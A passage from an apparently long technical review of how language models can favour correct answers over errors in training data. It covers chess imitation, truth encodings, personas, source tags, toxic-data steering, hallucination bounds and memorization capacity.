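| 0.25 | 92% | 3% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The family share is 0.3 in both columns. Low temperature amplifies whatever is most common, so it removes scattered errors and entrenches shared ones.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses chess to show that a model can in this way outperform everyone it imitates. The researchers trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The models did not exceed their sources at a temperature of 1, and the paper proves that in an idealized setting they can't. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as its sources do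 on average, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which is no higher than the best player's.

Low temperature works like a vote among the players. When the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 instead of 1, the share of its moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

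The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less varied, and they found less variety in the games with the higher rating limit. Random slips may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. A vote among players can't produce an idea that all of them miss.

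Chess also requires the pooling that made the MNIST result possible. After about the fifteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model usually can't find the most common move by comparing games that reached the same position. It has to treat similar positions alike, which Zhang and colleagues describe as compressing games into a shared internal representation.

In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of this shared structure. They invented a network of facts about fictional people, places and other entities, and simulated experts who each knew a random part of it. When an expert didn't know a fact, the simulation replaced one of the entities in that fact with another of the same type. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered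 more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding and about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 experts' answers were scattered.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real nonexperts often share misconceptions, but argue that a model can still surpass its sources if people write more about subjects they know well. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The result still depends on frequency, because the experts' choice of subjects makes correct answers more common in the corpus.

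### Where cancellation and compression make different predictions

When a test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, cancellation and the Compression–Consistency Principle lead to the same predictions, because frequency matching alone is enough to produce the predicted results. Greedy decoding doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a coherent false rule, but spreading the errors across more answers can produce such a gap by itself.

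The family share is more informative because cancellation by counting leaves it equal to the correct answer's frequency in the data. Krestnikov tested this with one, two and four random errors for each correct solution.

| Random errors per correct solution | Family share under frequency matching (%) | Measured family share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 |

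With four errors per correct solution, the errors together were more probable than the correct answer. But they were spread over about eight possible wrong answers per problem, so each had a probability of roughly 8% on average, far below the correct answer's 36%. Cancellation explains why the correct answer was still the most probable, but not why its measured share was above its frequency in all three corpora. The excess appears to grow with noise, from 6.3 to 16.1 percentage points, but among problems whose possible answers all had the same length it was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference does not shrink as errors become more common.

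Cancellation during training might account for some of the excess. If updates from random errors cancel while updates from correct solutions add up, a network could learn the correct rules before it learns to give the errors their full weight. Cancellation would then be one cause of the incomplete learning already considered as a source of the preference.

Isolated facts also distinguish the two accounts. In the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues, no general rule produces the correct answers, so they should have no advantage under the compression explanation, which relies on shared rules. Repetition was still enough for the model to find them.

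A corpus could also remove the scattering of wrong answers but keep the difference in description length. Each mathematical problem would have one arbitrary wrong answer, which the corpus would repeat as often as the correct one until the model had memorized it. Cancellation predicts a tie on these problems, because the probability of a wrong answer is no longer split among several alternatives. The compression hypothesis predicts that the model would still prefer the correct answers, because they follow from a rule, while the model has to store each wrong answer separately.

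## How models learn which sources are reliable

Web pages usually contain clues about who wrote them, and mistakes tend to occur together. A forum post that gets one medical fact wrong is more likely than an encyclopedia article to get the next one wrong. Counting how often each answer appears ignores these clues because it gives every page equal weight. A language model can lower its loss by using them to predict correct statements in some documents and false ones in others.

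Learning which sources are reliable is a form of compression, because it reduces the number of bits needed for the source assignment, which records whether each answer comes from the true system or a false one. But it doesn't produce a general preference for correct answers, because a model that tracks sources well will continue a conspiracy theorist's post as faithfully as an encyclopedia entry.

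### What a hidden truth variable saves

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduced the idea to four-token sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from the possible attributes. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore predicts whether the second is.

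Suppose there are 512 possible attributes, ρ is 0.5, and a model has memorized all the correct pairs. The cost of predicting the second attribute depends on whether the model uses the first pair:

- If it does, it can tell almost perfectly which kind of sequence it is reading. The second attribute costs practically nothing in a true sequence and log₂ 512, or 9 bits, in a random one, for an average of 4.5 bits.
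- If it doesn't, it has to give the correct attribute about half the probability and spread the other half over the whole list. The second attribute then costs about 1 bit in a true sequence and 10 in a random one, for an average of 5.49 bits.

The saving is 0.99 bits. As the list of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is exactly 1 bit. At ρ = 0.8 the two terms are 0.26 and 0.46, so the saving is 0.72 bits. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits. The model encodes the source with the first claim and doesn't need to encode it again for the second. In a document with twenty claims that were all true or all random, it would encode the source once instead of twenty times.

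Averaged over all sequences, this model isn't biased toward the truth. At ρ = 0.5, it gives the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 after a correct first attribute and 1/512 after a wrong one, which averages to the correct attribute's frequency in the corpus. So if nothing before an answer indicates whether it will be right, source tracking can't explain the 59% family share that Krestnikov measured.

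The calculation doesn't require either kind of source to be truthful. Suppose one consistent false rule supplies the attributes in the false sequences, so every subject has one true and one false attribute. Predicting the second attribute takes H(ρ) bits without the first pair and none with it, so the reduction is again H(ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the model would learn two groups of claims, each consistent with one rule, but nothing in the data would mark one group as true. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their setup means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject.

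### How a one-layer network notices a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on these sequences, mostly with a single attention layer, 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The network learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorized the correct pairs and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, even in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, it began to lower that probability when the first attribute was wrong. At about the same time, a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the network's internal activations) began to separate true sequences from false ones.

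The order makes sense, because a network can't recognize a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. The gain from the second step is also small at ρ = 0.99. The separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but later. It never appeared in these fully trained networks at ρ = 1, where there are no false sequences and so nothing to gain from separating them.

A simplified version of the network, in which every token has its own coordinates, shows how the network detects the mismatch. The attention layer sums a contribution from each earlier token. A subject contributes the attribute the network has memorized for it minus the subject itself, and an attribute contributes the subject it belongs to minus the attribute itself.

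- "France, Paris" gives (Paris − France) + (France − Paris), which cancels to zero.
- "France, Rome" gives (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), in which nothing cancels.

If each of the four terms has length 1 and points in its own direction, the second sum has length 2 and the first has length 0. In the trained network the terms have different sizes, so they only partly cancel, but the vector is still shorter after a correct pair.

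Layer normalization then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. The vector also contains the network's prediction for the second attribute. After a correct pair, it contains little else, so rescaling magnifies the prediction and the network predicts with high confidence. After a mismatch, the leftover terms make up much of the vector's length, so the prediction stays weak. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this model, no linear classifier could separate true from false at the first attribute without layer normalization.

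The network compares each attribute with the one it would have predicted, so it doesn't need a list of false statements. To make this comparison, it must store the correct attribute even in contexts where it won't predict it.

### Evidence from ordinary language

The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of plain English sentences that were both true or both false. They also tested Llama 3, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned the correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Yet a linear classifier using activations from the model's middle and later layers could tell true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations from the average for false sentences towards the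 average for true ones, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after a misleading context.

The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a set of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered independently, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

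One false mention therefore raises the chance that another mention in the article is false from about 2% to about 4%. This effect is statistically clear but helps a model little. Knowing the label of one mention reduces the information needed to encode the label of another by roughly 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if every article were entirely true or entirely false. An article has about 24 labeled mentions, so the evidence can add up, but the correlation is much weaker than in the artificial corpus, where it is perfect.

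The labels also record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate, so a correct report that a planned meeting did not take place counts as certain-false. A better test would count fact-checked claims across documents of very different quality, where the clustering could be much stronger than within professional news.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

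Real documents contain clues beyond their claims, such as vocabulary, tone and layout. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models use these clues to sort writers into groups they call personas. No writer is right about everything, so a model can form a general idea of truthfulness only by connecting writers who are reliable on different subjects.

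A linear classifier could predict whether Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, would answer a question truthfully from its activations on the question alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) was about 65%. Something in the wording of the question had already influenced whether the model's answer would be truthful.

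The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, which concerned unrelated facts.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (%) | Truthful answers, second set of misconceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 30.7 |

An automatic judge scored the TruthfulQA answers in the table, and people scored the second set. People also scored TruthfulQA answers, and their scores showed the same pattern, at 31.7%, 58.0% and 6.7%. Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so the fine-tuning probably changed which group of writers the model imitated. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the examples worked about as well as using all of them, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help.

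Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and part of the improvement may come from this simpler pattern. On the second set, the gain from truthful fine-tuning was smaller than the roughly 10-point margin of error, but the loss from untruthful fine-tuning was clear on both sets.

For a more controlled test, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations signed by invented agents. Each operator had two meanings, for example addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which counted as true. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false one. In the other corpus, each agent was truthful about a different selection of operators, so no group of agents was reliable across operators.

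The models then had to complete equations written by agents whose use of one operator they had never seen. When the corpus contained consistent groups, the models predicted true answers for an agent who had been truthful about the other operators and false answers for one who hadn't. Without such groups, they predicted false answers even for the most truthful agent, because the training agent whose known behavior was most similar used the false meaning of that operator.

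Joshi and colleagues also used classifiers to look for the true and false answers inside the network just before it gave its answer. The classifiers recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whichever type of agent had signed the equation. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation in less than 48% of cases. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the type of agent.

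The experiment made the true and false meanings equally hard to compute, so a preference for simpler answers cannot explain its results. Joshi and colleagues suggest that truth might be simpler in real text, but they did not test this. In later work by Ravfogel and colleagues, models developed a truth signal without signatures or differences in style, which shows that models can group statements solely by whether they agree with memorized facts.

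### When a source's record changes what a model learns

Besides affecting what a model predicts in a given context, source tracking can affect how much the model learns from a new text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random character strings as source names.

Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage contained definitions of the aliases, together with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two source tags, followed by text such as "xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so an alias defined as Cleopatra was described as a queen, while definitions with the second tag never matched. The second stage contained only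 new definitions, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering other questions. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters.

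Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the rare false definitions with that tag than on the rare true definitions with the bad tag.

One possible explanation is that learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves answers to the matching questions, because both push the model's parameters in similar directions. The two directions were closer for these definitions than for others, even before the model had trained on them. The effect also faded as the researchers averaged each update over more examples, as this theory predicts, but the models' general performance also declined.

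Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a result they can't explain. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

### The preference for formal text

Pretrained models already favor some sources. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Five texts in one style supported the first version, and five in another style supported the second. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these texts and then checked which version it assigned a higher probability.

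| Version favored | Alternative | Share of comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |

Comparing two answers at a time is less misleading here than in Krestnikov's tests, because there were only two versions for each person and both were equally common. A model that only matched frequencies would choose each version 50% of the time. The model preferred newspapers to novels even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% in a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

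A further experiment suggests that models favor a source because it agrees with other texts, rather than because its formal style is easier to predict. Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other about every person. For some of these people, neutral texts supported one group's claims or the other's. When this support was evenly split, the model favored neither group. When one group had more support, the model also favored that group's claims about people the neutral texts didn't mention. It could learn this even when the groups differed only in whether their issue numbers were above or below 1,000.

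The same method changed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. Balanced support removed the preference, and support that favored the novels by nine to one reversed it. The model had apparently learned during pretraining that formal texts usually agree with other texts, and it applied this to new claims. This rule is sensible in most subjects, but it favors falsehoods that many sources repeat or that are written in the style of a newspaper.

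The source's position also mattered. When Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. Code length explains this result because a model predicts text from left to right, so a name that comes after a claim can't shorten the code for that claim.

### Naming the source in the training data

If models benefit from knowing the source, developers can write it at the start of each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how this affects the number of facts a model can store. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented biographies and estimated the stored knowledge in bits per parameter. In the main test, an eighth of the training text was useful, meaning each fact in it appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most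 of whom appeared once or not at all.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge per parameter, compared with no junk at 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk, useful texts tagged | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk, useful texts tagged | 300 | No loss |

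The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts. It can't have done this by filling up the models' memory, because they learned almost none of it. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm, which fits the compression account, since a model can learn those biographies once and then needs few bits to encode each repeat. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts recovered most of the lost learning, although the model got no explanation of what the token meant.

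In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the method on real web pages. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes preserved the benefit, so the names seem to help mainly by showing which pages come from the same site.

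Naming a source in the prompt also changed the model's output. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Its parameters were the same each time, so the address changed how well the model used the knowledge it had stored. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely.

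*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback of labels, based on experiments with artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, and a tag could identify which one. The researchers then removed the tags and asked the models to complete a text from its first few tokens.

| Tokens in the prompt | Grammatical completions, trained without tags (%) | Trained with full tags (%) |
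|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 74.0 |
| 25 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 82.4 |

When a tag gives the source, a model has less to gain from learning to infer it from the text. This happened even though half of the training texts had no tags. With longer prompts, models trained with less detailed tags did slightly better than models trained without any. Tags did not lower the average loss on untagged text, and Gao and colleagues found no improvement there either. Their models needed a final stage of training without domain names. On difficult science questions with no domain name in the prompt, a model trained with domain names throughout scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without them.

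### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to remove

Filtering is the usual alternative to labeling. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering out toxic text helps if developers also correct the model afterwards. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total.

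They then reduced the toxicity in several ways, including steering and direct preference optimization (DPO). Steering finds the direction in the network's activations that distinguishes toxic text and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. This loss rises if the correction damages the model.

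| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, as the frequencies in its training data would suggest. With any of these corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and weak steering did much less damage. Strong steering was more damaging in the model with 4chan data, so the lowest toxicity score came with considerable damage. When toxic data made up more than about 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again.

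Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to better separation between concepts inside the model. In a network with more concepts than dimensions, some concepts must overlap, and in a toy network the overlap was greatest for concepts that were rare in the training data. If toxicity is rare in the data, removing it from the model's representations also disturbs unrelated concepts. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal activations detected toxic text more accurately when the models had been trained on more of it. As in the persona experiments, a model can become both better at recognizing a kind of text and more likely to produce it.

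### Filtering or labeling

These results favor labeling over filtering when reliable labels are easy to add. Source tags recovered most of the knowledge lost to junk, and only the good texts needed them, which is easier than finding all the bad ones. Filtering also removes the examples from which a model could learn to recognize bad text. Filtering is still the simpler choice for large amounts of varied junk with no useful content, because even tagged junk halved what the models learned when each fact appeared 100 times, and it took up most of the computing time.

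The advantage is less certain to carry over to false statements, because Allen-Zhu and Li's tag marked facts that appeared often, and Gao and colleagues' domain names marked websites. Toxic posts differ from other text in their wording, so a model can learn to recognize them without knowing any facts. But a wrong solution to an equation may look exactly like a correct one until the answer, so a model can detect it only if it can solve the equation or someone has labeled the solution.

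Labels for whole sources are also imprecise. Reliable publications make mistakes, and the experiment with the 95% tag suggests that a model would learn those mistakes more readily than corrections from a source with a bad record. Labeling individual claims would avoid this, but someone would first have to work out which claims are true.

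## Facts that stand alone and facts tied to others

Anyone who can add can work out a sum they have never seen, but no rule produces a stranger's birthday. A language model has to store the date, and a wrong date takes up just as much space as the right one. According to the compression explanation, correct answers have an advantage because they follow from shared rules, so the true birthday should have no advantage over a false one. The result should depend instead on how often each date appears in the training text and how much the model can store.

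The biographies in *Physics of Language Models* are invented, so we can calculate how many bits each fact takes to store. Each birth date is a random choice among 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possibilities, so a date takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer together take another 30.6 bits. Each biography also names the city where the person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Once a model has stored the headquarters of all 263 employers, it can fill in this city for millions of people without storing anything more.

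A false birth date takes 16 bits to store, the same as the true one, but a false working city doesn't match the employer's headquarters, so the model has to store it as an exception. The compression explanation could therefore apply to some facts in a biography and not to others.

### Facts that appear only once

Even a model trained on text without errors will invent some isolated facts if it predicts well, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can get those right by learning a rule.

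The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two unknown people. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so Turing's estimate is a 2 in 10 chance that the next statement from the same source will give a birthday that isn't in the corpus.

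A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays that aren't in its training text. Those dates can't be inferred from the text, so the model spreads the 20% over many possibilities, nearly all of them wrong. If it generates birthday statements, about a fifth of them will be false. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would give zero probability to a fifth of what the source produces.

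Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, and the theorem allows for this. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ F₁ − M − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of statements in the corpus, F₁ is the fraction of them whose fact appears only once, and M measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Take a million statements, an F₁ of 20%, and 67,199 possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are then about 0.004 and 0.007, so a calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 18.8% of the time.

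This form of the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. If only the first assumption holds, the third term grows in proportion to n. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this weaker version gives no meaningful limit once the corpus is large enough. In the example, the third term would be about 4,500, and subtracting it from 20% gives a negative number.

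The theorem also gives a minimum for the hallucination rate rather than a prediction of it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explored using the formula as an equation for the actual rate, but the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of them wrong. They proved that a calibrated learner can come close to this minimum error rate. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

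Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce such errors, but common tests encourage guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know". If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, a model would raise its expected score by guessing only if it was more than 90% confident.

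Both proofs assume that the training text is free of errors, so the falsehoods in them come from missing knowledge. A preference for short descriptions wouldn't help, because the right date has no shorter description than the wrong ones.

### How much a model can store

Even a fact that appears many times in the training data takes up some of a model's capacity. To measure that capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to recall them as accurately as it did. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured it with strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn.

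| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | Biographical facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Biographical facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |

These rates differ partly because the tasks differ. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model could use to answer questions, whereas Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in the code length of a string. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, and describes its measurements as amounts the models stored, not as upper limits. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

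Storing the 46.6 bits of one biography takes about 23 parameters at 2 bits per parameter and twice as many at 1 bit, so facts that a model sees less often take up more of the network. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Results from artificial biographies may not directly predict how much real knowledge a model can hold.

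Morris and colleagues also separated memorized details from general knowledge. They compared a text's code length under the trained model with its code length under a reference model, which represents knowledge of the general patterns. For ordinary text, the reference was a larger model trained on a much bigger collection that included the same training set. If a birthday takes 16 bits to encode under the reference model and 1 bit under the trained model, the trained model has memorized 15 bits. If both models can compute 2¹⁰⁰, a short code for the answer doesn't count as memorization.

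Models trained on ordinary text memorized details until they reached their capacity. With more data, they memorized less and relied more on general patterns. This fits the idea that limited capacity leads models to learn rules, although rules can't replace memorizing unrelated facts such as people's birthdays.

These measurements also make it unlikely that a lack of storage space caused the preference Krestnikov found. At 0.8 bits per parameter, an 86-million-parameter model can store about 69 million bits. The first corpus contained 5,000 random errors of about 3.6 bits each, or about 18,000 bits in all. Krestnikov's models saw each error far fewer than 1,000 times, which would have reduced their capacity. But capacity would have had to fall by a factor of more than 3,000 before the errors no longer fit.

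### Common facts before rare ones

When a corpus contains more facts than a model can hold, an efficient compressor should keep the ones that save the most bits. Storing a 16-bit date takes 16 bits once and saves up to 16 bits each time the date appears. Storing a date that appears 1,000 times can therefore save almost 16,000 bits overall, while storing one that appears only once gives no net saving.

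Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest code for the data X that any model with a description of at most C bits can achieve:

h(C) = min { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(P_M) ≤ C }

P_M is the probability distribution of model M, and K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. When C is very small, the model has room only for patterns that occur everywhere, such as grammar. As C grows, the best model adds common facts, then rarer ones, and finally random details of the training text.

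To turn this into predictions, Pan and colleagues describe how facts enter a corpus. Each new sentence either repeats a known fact or introduces a new one. After n − 1 sentences about K different facts, the next sentence repeats fact k, which has appeared N_k times, with probability

(N_k − a) / (n − 1 + b)

and introduces a new fact with probability (b + aK) / (n − 1 + b). The constants a and b control how quickly new facts appear. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, suppose that 100 sentences have covered ten facts. A fact that has appeared 40 times comes up next with a probability of 39%, a fact that has appeared once with 0.5%, and a new fact with 6%. Common facts therefore become more common, while new ones keep arriving.

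Over time, this process produces a power law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−1/a). Pan and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the loss for the best possible model of C bits falls as C^(1−1/a), so doubling the capacity halves it when a = 0.5. Their bound for more training text shows why grammar is learned first. With a = 0.5 and 100 times as many sentences, the part due to grammar shrinks by a factor of 100 and the part due to facts by a factor of ten.

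They tested these predictions on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, but made some people appear much more often than others. Small models learned only the most common facts, and larger ones learned progressively rarer facts. Each model had a frequency threshold below which it got facts wrong, even if they had appeared many times in its training data and it had trained long enough. This is a cause of hallucination that the theorem on facts seen once doesn't cover. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed until the models reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply.

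The order in which models learn facts is weak evidence for compression, since any learner that improves with repetition would learn common facts first. The threshold that depends on model size is more specific evidence, because it suggests that models with limited capacity keep the facts that save the most bits. But Pan and colleagues' proof concerns an ideal model that already knows the true distribution, and doesn't show that ordinary training finds such a model.

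Their corpus also contains no contradictions. When sources conflict, efficient compression preserves a falsehood that is common and not tied to other facts. For example, if a real corpus gives a false birthday eight times and the true one twice, a model with room for only one date saves more bits by storing the false one.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, showed in 2022 that the language models of the time repeated falsehoods common among people. Kalai and colleagues note that the later stages of training have since reduced errors of this kind. A finished chatbot's avoidance of a popular myth is therefore weak evidence that predicting text alone would have taught it the truth.

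### A renamed world

Most facts are less isolated than birthdays. Many texts depend on the facts that Paris is the capital of France, lies on the Seine and has hosted the Olympic Games. A false claim about Paris can conflict with all of them, so true claims might have an advantage over false ones when facts are connected that they lack when facts are isolated.

Krestnikov tested a special case of this with 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Software replaced the names using one fixed list, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models trained on an equal mixture of original and renamed paragraphs. Krestnikov then compared the models' scores on the two versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

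| Parameters | Original scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 48.7 |
| 12 million | 46.6 |
| 26 million | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 45.9 |

Each paragraph has only one renamed version, so a model that just matched frequencies would score 50%. The models showed no preference for the original names.

The compression explanation predicts this because consistent renaming preserves the relations between names. If many original paragraphs connect Paris with France, just as many renamed ones connect Tokyo with Japan. That pair happens to be correct, although most of the renamed text is false. Anything a model can learn about one set of paragraphs has a counterpart in the other with an equally short description.

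Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 different names a total of 20,000 times. A list that assigns each name a replacement takes about 10 bits per name, or 10,000 bits, and lets a receiver turn every original paragraph into its renamed version. If each mention instead got its own random replacement, specifying the replacements would take about 200,000 bits, and the total would grow with every new mention.

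The result has two weaknesses. Renamed paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and only 1% of pairs had equal lengths, so the scores slightly below 50% don't show that models favored the renamed text. The models had also learned little about the names. In a smaller test with one name per paragraph, models with 86 million parameters that had trained only on original text gave the original name 69% of the combined probability of that name and its fixed replacement. A model that had learned the facts well would have given it close to 100%. Models that have barely learned which names belong together can't make much use of a conflict between them, so larger models might respond differently.

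In another version of the test, Krestnikov replaced each name with a random one of the same type, and the original scored higher in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs, compared with 46% to 49% for consistent renaming. This difference does not by itself show that models filter out random replacements, because each false paragraph was one of a very large number of possible ones. A typical paragraph had about eight names to replace, so even with only 100 possible names for each, there would be 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, possible false paragraphs.

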